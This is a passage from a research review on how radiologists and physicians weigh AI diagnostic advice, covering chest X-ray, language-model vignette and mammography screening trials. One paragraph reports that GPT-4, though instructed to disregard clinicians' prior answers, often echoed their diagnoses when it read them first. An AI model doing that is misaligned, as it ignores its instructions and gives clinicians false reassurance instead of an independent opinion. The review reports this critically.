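Assisted radiologists get so few cases because they are rarely the best of the three options. When the AI is confident that there is no disease, its prediction improves radiologists' answers, but they move only part of the way toward it, so the AI alone does better still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists working alone do best, because seeing its prediction makes their answers less accurate. Automation neglect helps explain the first result, and signal dependence neglect helps explain the second.

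If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's prediction, there would never be a reason to hide it from them, so the best policy would split cases between the AI alone and radiologists who see its prediction. With the cost of a missed diagnosis set at $10,000, the AI would decide the 21% of cases in which the radiologist would have made the same decision anyway. The argument for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore depends on the assumption that training can't correct radiologists' mistakes in updating.

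The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. In a hospital that used this policy, they would soon realize that they were getting the cases that were difficult for the AI, and might read them differently. The calculation considers one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several, and the best reader for one may not be the best for another.

This last simplification may explain why other researchers got a very different result from the same data. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained a program to choose among the same three options for 14 findings. The AI alone, unaided radiologists and assisted radiologists were each correct about 92% of the time. A program that could choose only between the AI and unaided radiologists was correct 92.0% of the time, and adding assisted radiologists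 as a third option raised this to 97.5%.

The program did just as well using only the finding in question, with no information about the patient, so its gains must have come from choosing the best reader for each finding. Agarwal and colleagues instead chose the best reader for each patient within one finding. The two results are compatible, since assisted radiologists could be the best choice for some findings but rarely for airspace opacity. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers into a single opinion for each X-ray, which hides individual errors, so their figure probably overstates what a hospital could achieve by sending each case to one radiologist.

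Either kind of policy would need to change with a hospital's workload. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that adapts without retraining when the value placed on the expert's time changes, and also chooses how to present the AI's output. In tests that included records of radiologists working with AI, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better.

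### How far the results can be trusted

One objection is that the study judges both radiologists and the AI against a standard set by a panel of radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues respond that definitive tests are lacking, that US regulators often accept similar panels when evaluating medical AI, and that patients would probably benefit from diagnoses closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists. They also repeated the analysis with other standards.

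The AI's advantage does not hold under all of these changes. It outperforms 78% of radiologists when the panel's answers are the standard, but only 43% to 48% when the standard is the average answer of the other participants. The panel is probably the better standard, since its members were more specialized and a standard based on participants' answers would count their shared mistakes as correct. Still, the claim that the AI was better than most radiologists depends on trusting the panel's five members.

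The finding that AI did not help on average is better supported. When radiologists' assessments were compared with those of the other participants, AI made their errors 0.8 to 1.9 points larger. When they were compared with the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict, AI made their errors 0.6 points smaller. The researchers found no large benefit under any standard they tried.

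The comparison of the three models is less certain because the researchers did not register it in advance. The same model performed best when they repeated the comparison on all findings with an AI prediction, with b again at 0.26 and d at 1.07. It also performed best under a different statistical method, which left its weights unchanged but lowered b in the other two models to 0.12 and −0.01. The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is therefore fairly consistent, but the estimate of how much weight they give the AI is very uncertain if we assume they account for the overlap. The delegation analysis avoids this problem because it uses the radiologists' observed decisions rather than any of the three models.

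Fear of missing a disease, and being sued for it, could also account for part of the harm. A radiologist with this fear might report whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's. This "max rule" would explain why middling AI predictions raised radiologists' estimates, without any confusion about shared evidence. But a radiologist who strictly followed the rule would never lower an estimate, and participants did lower theirs, on average, when the AI was confident that there was no disease. They might still follow a milder version, adjusting their estimates in both directions but more readily upward.

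No patient's health depended on the answers, so participants may have been less careful than they are at work. To check this, the researchers compared them with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford. On the two main findings, each group disagreed with the panel 19.4% of the time. Across all findings with an AI prediction, participants did about as well as the original radiologists or 2 percentage points worse, depending on how one counts uncertain wording in the original reports.

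This is good evidence that participants made a normal effort, but the original radiologists had no AI, so it can't show how people treat an AI's advice when they are responsible for the patient. The experiment also couldn't show how they treat that advice after months of daily use. At the hospitals Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year, so the weight participants gave the AI's advice over a few sessions may not last.

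The AI used in the experiment is now old. Agarwal and colleagues point out that CheXpert resembles later commercial products, but it analyzes images of only 320 by 320 pixels and outputs only probabilities. Newer systems can draft the whole report. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes a study in a working hospital in which junior radiologists edited drafts from one such system, Janus-Pro-CXR. Experts gave the resulting reports an average quality score of 4.37, compared with 4.11 for reports that junior radiologists wrote without AI.

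So it would be wrong to conclude from the 2019 algorithm that AI can't help radiologists. A quality score can't show whether they would still give a better AI too little weight, because it doesn't measure how much more they could have gained. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to generative AI.

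## Randomized trials of physicians using language models

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's predictions on the screen without having to ask for them. A physician who consults a chatbot has to decide what to ask, read several paragraphs in reply, and then write a diagnosis. The physician can miss a good suggestion at any of these steps, and not always because they gave the AI too little weight.

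### A trial with GPT-4 in 2023

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found, to their surprise, that GPT-4 alone scored far better than physicians who could consult it. They recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023, about half of them still in training. Half of the group could use ChatGPT Plus, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4, in addition to their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources.

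Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The cases described real patients and came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers left out very simple and very rare cases and replaced some giveaway terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash" for "livedo reticularis".

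Graders scored the physicians' answers using a method called structured reflection. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders didn't know which group had written an answer, and could give it up to 19 points: 3 for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against them, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps.

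The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with ChatGPT had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so this difference could also be due to chance.

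GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. This part of the study was exploratory and based on 18 answers, three for each of the six cases. The researchers wrote the prompt and refined it over several attempts, which a busy physician would not do.

Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without access to it, with an interval from 2 to 30. For automation neglect, the relevant comparison is with physicians who had access to it, and GPT-4's median score was also 16 points higher than theirs.

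Six cases are too few to estimate such a gap precisely. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later gave the same vignettes to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and collected one answer per case. The model's median score was 97%, higher than GPT-4's. Its estimated lead over the physicians who had used GPT-4 was 18.6 points, but the interval ran from −2.0 to 39.3.

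### Three ways to lose a right answer

Suppose the correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which bits of fatty plaque break loose and block small arteries. The clues are a lacy rash and a recent heart catheterization. A physician with ChatGPT could score badly on this case for three reasons:

- They ask only about causes of a lacy rash and never mention the catheterization, so ChatGPT doesn't suggest the embolism.
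- They paste in the whole case, read that cholesterol embolism is the likeliest diagnosis, and reject it.
- They get the diagnosis right but write so little about the evidence that they lose points.

Only the physician who read the AI's correct answer and rejected it has discounted the AI. Trusting it more would not improve the other physicians' scores.

The researchers suspected that many physicians had asked the wrong questions. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, told Advisory Board (2024) that many treated ChatGPT as a search engine, and that only a fraction of the physicians realized they could paste in the entire case and ask for a comprehensive answer.

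*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation using the chat logs. It sorted physicians' inputs into four styles: pasting the whole case, pasting parts of it, summarizing it, and typing short queries. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common. No style was associated with higher scores, either in the 95 cases from this trial or in 158 from a similar trial about treatment decisions.

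Physicians chose their own style, so this comparison doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had pasted in the whole case. Perhaps some did so because they were stuck. But if missing information were the main problem, those who gave ChatGPT everything should have done better. Physicians also skipped the chatbot too rarely for that to explain much. According to *Physicians case entry styles when using GPT 4 chatbots*, a summary of the study, one or two physicians skipped it on four of the six vignettes.

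There is less evidence on how often physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. Lifespan Research Institute reports that physicians often dismissed valid suggestions. Measuring this would require checking, for each case, whether ChatGPT had named the right diagnosis and whether the physician then adopted it. Siden and colleagues analyzed what physicians typed but left the question of how they interpreted the replies to future research.

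The scoring method could account for part of the gap even if physicians and GPT-4 were equally good at diagnosis, because it awards points for evidence and a chatbot writes out its reasons at length whenever asked. A physician who named three plausible candidates, got the final diagnosis and next steps completely right, and earned half of the points for evidence would score 13 out of 19, or 68%, which is below the median of both groups. Chen told Lifespan Research Institute that physicians who are confident in a diagnosis probably don't "waste time or space" explaining it. Stanford HAI's *AI can improve medical diagnostic accuracy* likewise describes the lower scores as a sign that physicians expressed less comprehensive reasoning.

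Later results support this concern. In a trial of treatment decisions, described below, answers scored about 0.3 points higher for every 100 extra characters. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. This adjustment may go too far, since an answer may be longer because it covers more of what matters. Still, the result suggests that such trials partly measure thoroughness in writing.

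### When the AI has the whole case

A cleaner test for discounting would give the AI the full case and score only the diagnosis. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) came close in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They built AMIE, a Google language model with extra training on medical text, and loaded each case into its chat window in advance. Physicians began with a suggested question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons.

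Twenty internists worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two internists read each case, and each first listed up to ten possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list with web search and other references, while the other could also use AMIE. Specialists judged whether each list contained the confirmed diagnosis.

The physicians' unaided lists contained the correct diagnosis 33.6% of the time. This rose to 44.5% after they used search and 51.8% after they used AMIE, still below the 59.1% for AMIE's own lists.

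AMIE's lists included the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, about 20 more than the assisted physicians' lists. So in at least 20 or so cases, the physician's final list must have lacked a correct diagnosis that AMIE's list included. The true number could be much higher, because physicians would also have been right in some cases that AMIE got wrong.

The physicians usually had room for the missing diagnosis. Assisted lists averaged 7.6 entries out of a permitted ten, and an extra entry did not lower the score on this measure. However, removing far-fetched possibilities may be good clinical practice, since every diagnosis on a real patient's list could lead to more tests.

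In interviews, physicians said they discarded AMIE suggestions they considered inaccurate or irrelevant. McDuff and colleagues think this could explain the remaining gap, and they suspect that physicians also stuck to the lists they had written before seeing AMIE's. Both are forms of discounting. But several physicians also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE to wrong answers. Correct answers lost this way were not discounted by the physicians.

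AMIE was less useful for choosing among the candidates. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases after using AMIE and 24.3% after using search, while AMIE alone did so in 29.2%. It mainly helped by adding diagnoses the physician had not considered. Physicians added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases after using AMIE, compared with 37 after using search. They dropped it about equally often, in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search.

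### Asking the AI first or second

If physicians are reluctant to revise what they have already written, they might do better to consult the AI before forming an opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same six vignettes and scoring method as Goh and colleagues.

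The AI was again GPT-4, but with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the case. The AI analyzed it, then produced a table showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians read the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians wrote their answers first, pasted them in with the case, and could then revise them.

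Clinicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85%. Those who consulted it second averaged 82%, up from 75% before they saw its output. The AI alone averaged 87% on 30 answers, with a median of 89.5%.

No group worked without AI from start to finish, so the AI-second group's improvement from 75% to 82% includes any gain from taking a second look at the case. The AI-first group's advantage over the unaided 75% doesn't have this problem, because it compares two randomly assigned groups. But the clinicians who wrote the unaided answers knew they could revise them later, and may have put less effort into them.

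Longer explanations don't account for all of the improvement. The final diagnosis and next steps are worth only 4 of the 19 points, but nearly half of the AI-second group's gain came from them. Scores on those 4 points rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, so this result supports running a larger trial more than it supports changing practice. In the chest X-ray experiment, answering unaided first made no detectable difference to AI's effect.

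Consulting the AI first might help because clinicians who have not committed to a diagnosis may be more open to the AI's. If the AI scores higher than they do, this openness improves the average result, but it would also make them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Researchers can test for this by planting errors in the AI's answers.

The AI's opinion can also lose its independence if the AI reads the clinician's opinion first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the AI went second, compared with 3% where it went first. The AI was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers but did not always do so. A clinician who then feels reassured by the AI's agreement is showing a form of signal dependence neglect, since the AI's opinion is partly based on their own. Clinicians can avoid this by writing down an answer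 first but keeping it out of the chat until the AI has given its own.

Clinicians did not accept everything the AI wrote. In one case, it described a patient as having a fever. A clinician in the AI-first group objected that the temperature was only 99.6 °F, below the usual cutoff of 100.4 °F, and the AI agreed.

### When the AI has less of an advantage

Assisted physicians can also do about as well as the AI alone because the AI is not much better than physicians at the task. This may have happened in the trial of treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), in which 92 physicians worked through five vignettes. The questions concerned what to do next, and many had no single right answer. For example, the best plan for a patient with a 2-centimeter lung nodule could be an immediate biopsy, a scheduled biopsy, a scan, or repeated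 imaging, depending on the patient's life expectancy, wishes, and likelihood of coming back.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those with only their usual resources scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two physician groups was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), so the AI did help in this trial. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

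Assisted physicians did about as well as the AI alone, but that doesn't show that they gave it the right weight. The interval for the difference extends about 8 points in either direction. And if physicians know things that GPT-4 misses, someone who combined the two correctly would be more accurate than either alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found this in a trial with medical students, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. Students who used a language model were more accurate than both the model alone and students who used conventional resources.

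Physicians in a more recent trial did not do as well. In September 2026, medical news sites reported that certified diagnostic software had made physicians faster but no more accurate. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues had posted the trial, called ALLIANCE, as a preprint on medRxiv. They randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use either conventional search tools or Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Each physician diagnosed three patients with rheumatic diseases, first unaided and then with the assigned tool.

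According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians' share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Physicians using Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, and those using search averaged 206. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same rate as the physicians who used it.

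The software was no more accurate than a physician with a search engine, so physicians were not neglecting a more accurate source. In an exploratory analysis, they relied on it too much, often following it when it was wrong and seldom rejecting it when it was right. Their average confidence after using it was 57%, far above their accuracy. Only about a quarter of them were rheumatologists, so many may have felt they knew too little to question its answers.

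The trial used three cases, all from published case reports, and a different selection could have made the software look considerably better or worse. One case was Cogan syndrome, a rare disease that inflames the eyes and damages hearing. Even so, the trial is a reason not to assume that the 2023 result applies to physicians in general. Whether they rely on a language model too little or too much may depend on the model, the disease, and how much they know about it.

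### Newer models on their own

On most measures, language models have improved greatly since the first of these trials. Brodeur and colleagues found the largest gain on the five vignettes about treatment decisions, where the median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for physicians who had used GPT-4. On the six diagnostic vignettes, GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room for improvement, so we can't tell from o1-preview's 97% how much better it is at diagnosis.

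The Substack author allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 55-point gap on treatment between o1-preview and physicians with conventional resources can't be cleanly attributed to a better model. The vignettes are scored by rewarding correct points without penalizing wrong ones, so a long answer that mentions every reasonable action can score higher than one from a physician who writes down only the two or three they would take.

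Brodeur and colleagues also tested the related model o1 on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department, using text taken directly from their health records. The model and two experienced physicians gave possible diagnoses at three points during each visit. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

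| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. But it was compared with only two physicians, who were reading records rather than examining patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

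Results from other tests are more mixed. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant advantage for o1-preview in naming the diagnoses that a physician must not miss, such as those that could quickly kill the patient. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities beforehand. That weakness matters for how physicians should use the models, because the main benefit to physicians in McDuff and colleagues' trial was a longer list of possible diagnoses.

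Some systems also choose which tests to order, a step that vignettes usually leave out. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than generalist physicians did and chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

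The table lists the trials by the age of their results because the order of journal publication is misleading. McDuff and colleagues had posted a first version of their results by November 2023, before Goh and colleagues had finished theirs. The last column shows the AI's score minus the assisted score. The trials scored different things, so only the rows for the six vignettes are directly comparable.

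| Trial | What the score measures | Without AI | Assisted | AI alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, posted 2023 | Correct diagnosis on the list | 33.6% unaided, 44.5% with search | 51.8% | 59.1% | 7.3 |
| Goh and colleagues, 2023 | Six vignettes, median | 74% | 76% | 92% | 16 |
| Treatment decisions, 2023–24 | Five vignettes, mean | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 0.7 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second, 2024–25 | Six vignettes, mean | 75% | 82% | 87% | 5 |
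| Everett and colleagues, AI first, 2024–25 | Six vignettes, mean | 75% | 85% | 87% | 2 |
| ALLIANCE, posted 2026 | First-choice diagnosis correct | 22.2% unaided, 35.0% with search | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

On the six vignettes, the gap fell from 16 points to between 2 and 5. Everett and colleagues credit the way they tailored GPT-4 to work with clinicians. The AI alone scored slightly lower in the later trial, so a better model can't explain the change. Participants in the later trial also got a demonstration and had more experience with such tools. About one in twelve had never used generative AI, compared with one in six in the earlier trial. The two trials also used different graders. Neither trial randomly assigned clinicians to the old or new chatbot, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

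The improvement shows that much of the original gap was avoidable. A demonstration and a better prompt brought physicians close to the machine's score, which would be unexpected if they had a fixed reluctance to take a machine's advice. The remaining gap in the later trial was too small to distinguish from chance.

This progress was with GPT-4, which was already old when the trial took place. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview without a physician and took the assisted scores from the earlier trials. On treatment decisions, o1-preview scored about 42 points higher than physicians who used GPT-4, but this comparison doesn't show how well physicians would do with o1-preview. If they adopted most of its advice, the gap between their scores and the model's could be as small as it was with GPT-4. Discounting its advice would lower their scores much more than in any of the trials in the table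 if they gave it only the weight that GPT-4 had deserved.

### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes are good for detecting discounting because they give the AI and the physician nearly the same information. If an assisted physician does worse than the AI alone, the physician can't claim to have known something about the patient that the AI didn't. In McDuff and colleagues' study, the physicians even had an advantage, because they could see images and tables of test results, while AMIE could read only the main text.

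Vignettes exaggerate how much physicians should defer to an AI in practice, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and picked out the facts worth writing down. Ethan Goh told Advisory Board that the cases presented information "in a way that doesn't mimic real life". In a clinic, the physician has to gather and select those facts, and also notices things that never reach the chatbot, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

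The choice of cases also limits the results. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes its cases as puzzles, and physicians rarely see such patients. Most physicians would diagnose an ordinary cough or sore back correctly without help, so the AI would have fewer errors to correct and ignoring it would matter less. The emergency department records are closer to ordinary work because Brodeur and colleagues selected the patients at random, but they tested the written answers of the AI and physicians separately, not what a physician would do after reading the AI's opinion.

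## What clinicians do with AI findings in everyday practice

Hospitals and screening programs now have records of what clinicians do with AI advice when making decisions about real patients. Many of these records come from breast cancer screening, in which radiologists check the mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms and recall those who need more tests.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI program independently read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women between April 2021 and June 2022. MedTech Dive reports that if any of the three found something abnormal, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. Radiologists could therefore dismiss a flag that only the AI had raised.

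Karin Dembrower and colleagues analyzed these discussions in *Radiology* in March 2025. The table uses figures from two news reports on their analysis, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the last column.

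| Who flagged the mammogram | Number flagged | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged were recalled after discussion about a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist. Yet the AI's flags led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses per 1,000 flags. The two groups had only 19 and 9 cancers, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

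The contrast was sharper among women flagged by two of the three readers. Those flagged by the AI and one radiologist had cancer about seven times as often as those flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, yet they were recalled less often after discussion.

Dembrower and colleagues think radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, which would make AI look less useful in screening than it could be. They also offer an explanation that doesn't fault the radiologists: the AI may flag mammograms on which the signs of cancer are harder for a radiologist to see.

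### Judging rejected advice by the yield of accepted advice

The 22% figure covers only the 86 women whom radiologists recalled after the AI alone had flagged them. It doesn't show whether radiologists should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged, because it leaves out the 1,800 they didn't recall.

The 22% yield among recalled women doesn't show how many cancers the discussion missed among the 1,800 who weren't recalled. If none of the 1,800 had cancer, the discussion caught every cancer the AI had found and spared these women an unnecessary recall. If 40 of them had cancer, it missed two cancers for every one it caught.

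The lower yield from radiologists' flags doesn't prove that clinicians held the AI's flags to a stricter standard either. Suppose 36 of the 86 women had tumors that were obvious once pointed out, each with a 48% chance of cancer, and the other 50 each had a 3.4% chance. The expected total would be 19 cancers, which is what the hospital found. The clinicians in the discussion could have recalled anyone with at least a 3.4% chance, whether the AI or a colleague had flagged her, and the women recalled after an AI flag could still have had a much higher average chance of cancer.

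Detecting underweighting requires knowing how many of the women who came closest to being recalled had cancer. If the clinicians in the discussion had recalled women flagged by the AI as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, they would have recalled 267 of the women the AI flagged instead of 86. Six of the additional 181 women would need to have cancer to match the cancer rate among women recalled after a single radiologist's flag.

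Radiologists find out only later whether an AI flag they dismissed was a cancer. The woman gets no biopsy, so any cancer is found when she develops symptoms before her next screening (an interval cancer) or when the next mammogram reveals it. Dembrower and colleagues planned to count the interval cancers once enough time had passed, so the figure of 10 cancers per 1,000 AI flags is a minimum.

### Three years after a dismissed flag

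Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) avoided the wait by using old mammograms in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centers and traced what happened to the women over 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. The researchers replaced the second reader with a Google AI program and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the resulting cases. The readers' decisions affected no patients, but the readers followed their centers' normal procedures.

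The readers dismissed the AI's flags on 2,400 women. Of these women, 93 (3.9%) had cancer or developed it during the follow-up, and the other 2,307 were healthy. Accepting these flags would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each of the 93.

That is a poor trade-off by British standards, since about 20% of the women recalled with the AI's help had cancer. Dismissing most of these flags was sensible as an overall policy. But did the readers dismiss the AI's flags more readily than they would have dismissed a colleague's?

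Warren and colleagues also had the readers arbitrate cases in which both original readers were human. The published rates imply that the arbitrators dismissed roughly 2,390 women in this arm, about 56 of whom (2.3%) had cancer. Cancer was more common among women whose AI flags were dismissed, as one would expect if the arbitrators required more convincing evidence to accept a flag from the AI than one from a human reader.

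Much of the difference may have a simpler cause. The program draws boxes around suspicious areas, and experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, no box was in the right place. A reader who looks at the box and sees normal tissue has good reason to dismiss it, even if there is a tumor elsewhere. If one counts only the 48 women for whom the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, the rate falls to 2.0%, about the same as for human flags. (Nobody can make the same correction for the human readers, whose marks were often missing from the records.)

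Most of the lost cancers were also hard to see. The original screening had found 13 of them, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next screening three years later. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged about a third of the women with interval or next-round cancers. After arbitration, about 8% to 9% of these women were still flagged. Arbitration therefore removed most of the chance the AI had offered to find some cancers years earlier.

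So radiologists may have asked somewhat more of the AI than of their colleagues, but nothing like the threefold difference in Stockholm's recall rates.

An experiment in Strasbourg suggests that radiologists' response to AI marks depends on what is marked as well as on the marks' source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. When the first reading was equally right or wrong, the radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if the marks came from the AI. Most of this advantage came from the radiologists removing the AI's false alarms. They corrected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but 21% of those on benign masses, so some of the AI's errors were easier to spot than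 others.

The radiologists also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks. In half of the cases, they knew whether the first reader was a person or a program, and this raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Greater skepticism is useful when the AI is wrong, but it becomes neglect when clinicians also discount too many of its correct findings.

### When most alarms are false

Radiologists had spent years dismissing a computer's marks before the current generation of AI. Older computer-aided detection software marked patterns on mammograms that resembled a tumor or a cluster of calcium. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* compared an older product with an AI-based one on 242 mammograms without cancer. The older product put false marks on 83% of them, and the newer one on 52%.

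Suppose 1,000 women are screened, six have cancer, and the software marks all six. At the older product's rate of false marks, it also marks about 825 healthy women, so a marked mammogram has a 0.7% chance of showing cancer. At the newer product's rate, the chance is still only 1.1%. A radiologist who ignored nearly every mark would be right nearly every time but would sometimes dismiss a mark on a real tumor.

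Current programs can produce far fewer false marks than older ones. Warren and colleagues counted 0.12 false marks per healthy woman for Google's program, compared with 1.59 per case for older software in an earlier British study. A radiologist who dismissed the new program's marks as readily as the old software's would badly underweight them. However, for the 93 cancers that readers dismissed, Google's program had placed an average of 1.27 false marks, which may have distracted readers from the correct ones.

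Screening programs also choose how suspicious a mammogram must look before the AI raises an alert. Two programs have published results from live use that can be compared with Stockholm's. In Aberdeen, radiologists took another look whenever the AI advised a recall and routine reading had not led to one (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). In Germany, the alert appears only after a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal that the AI classified as highly suspicious (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

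| | Aberdeen | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags on mammograms that radiologists had passed | 1,345 | 1,886 | 2,233 |
| Share of all women whose mammograms the AI read | 12.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Flags that led to a recall | 4.1% | 4.6% | 24% |
| Cancer among those recalled | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 flags | 8 | 10 | 91 |

German radiologists saw the fewest alerts per woman and acted on them most often. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%), and about half of these led to a recall after further discussion. People who give the AI reasonable weight would behave this way, since alerts are better evidence when a strict program issues them rarely. However, the programs also used different software and procedures, so the strictness of the alerts is only one possible explanation.

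In Aberdeen, 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and only 7 of those 848 women were recalled. A routine reading takes only about a minute, so the short reviews don't necessarily mean that radiologists rushed. In more than half of the dismissals, radiologists had compared the mammogram with an earlier one and seen no notable change.

Earlier images are a legitimate reason to overrule an AI, but they can also mislead. In London, 75% of the women whose cancers the readers dismissed had earlier images on file, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. In about two thirds of the dismissed cancers with earlier images, readers said those images had changed their decision. Some of the tumors had apparently changed too little since the earlier images to raise concern.

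Neither the Aberdeen nor the German results show what happened to the women whose AI flags radiologists rejected. De Vries and colleagues were still waiting for three-year follow-up in Aberdeen, and Eisemann and colleagues wrote that the 1,156 rejections in Germany could be either sound decisions or missed chances to find cancer early.

### Overruling an all-clear

The opposite kind of disagreement, in which radiologists recall a woman whose mammogram the AI classified as normal, is easier to judge because further tests show within weeks whether she had cancer.

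The German program tagged 59% of mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists nonetheless sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. About one in 95 of these recalls found cancer, compared with roughly one in seven of all recalls in the AI group.

Not all of these recalls can fairly be called neglect, because often only one of the two radiologists was using the AI and the other never saw the tag. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if everyone had accepted the tag, the AI group would have had 15% fewer recalls than the group without AI and still detected 16.7% more cancers. In practice, radiologists could overrule the tag, and the AI group had 2.5% fewer recalls and detected 17.6% more cancers.

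Of the women recalled after discussion in Stockholm, 623 had been flagged by one or both radiologists but not by the AI. Eighteen of them had cancer, or one in 35. These recalls can reasonably be defended if finding one cancer justifies recalling 35 women, but the same standard should then apply when the AI flags a woman. Another 388 women were not recalled after discussion, although both the AI and a radiologist had flagged them. If just 11 or 12 of them had cancer, their average risk was as high as that of the 623 who were recalled.

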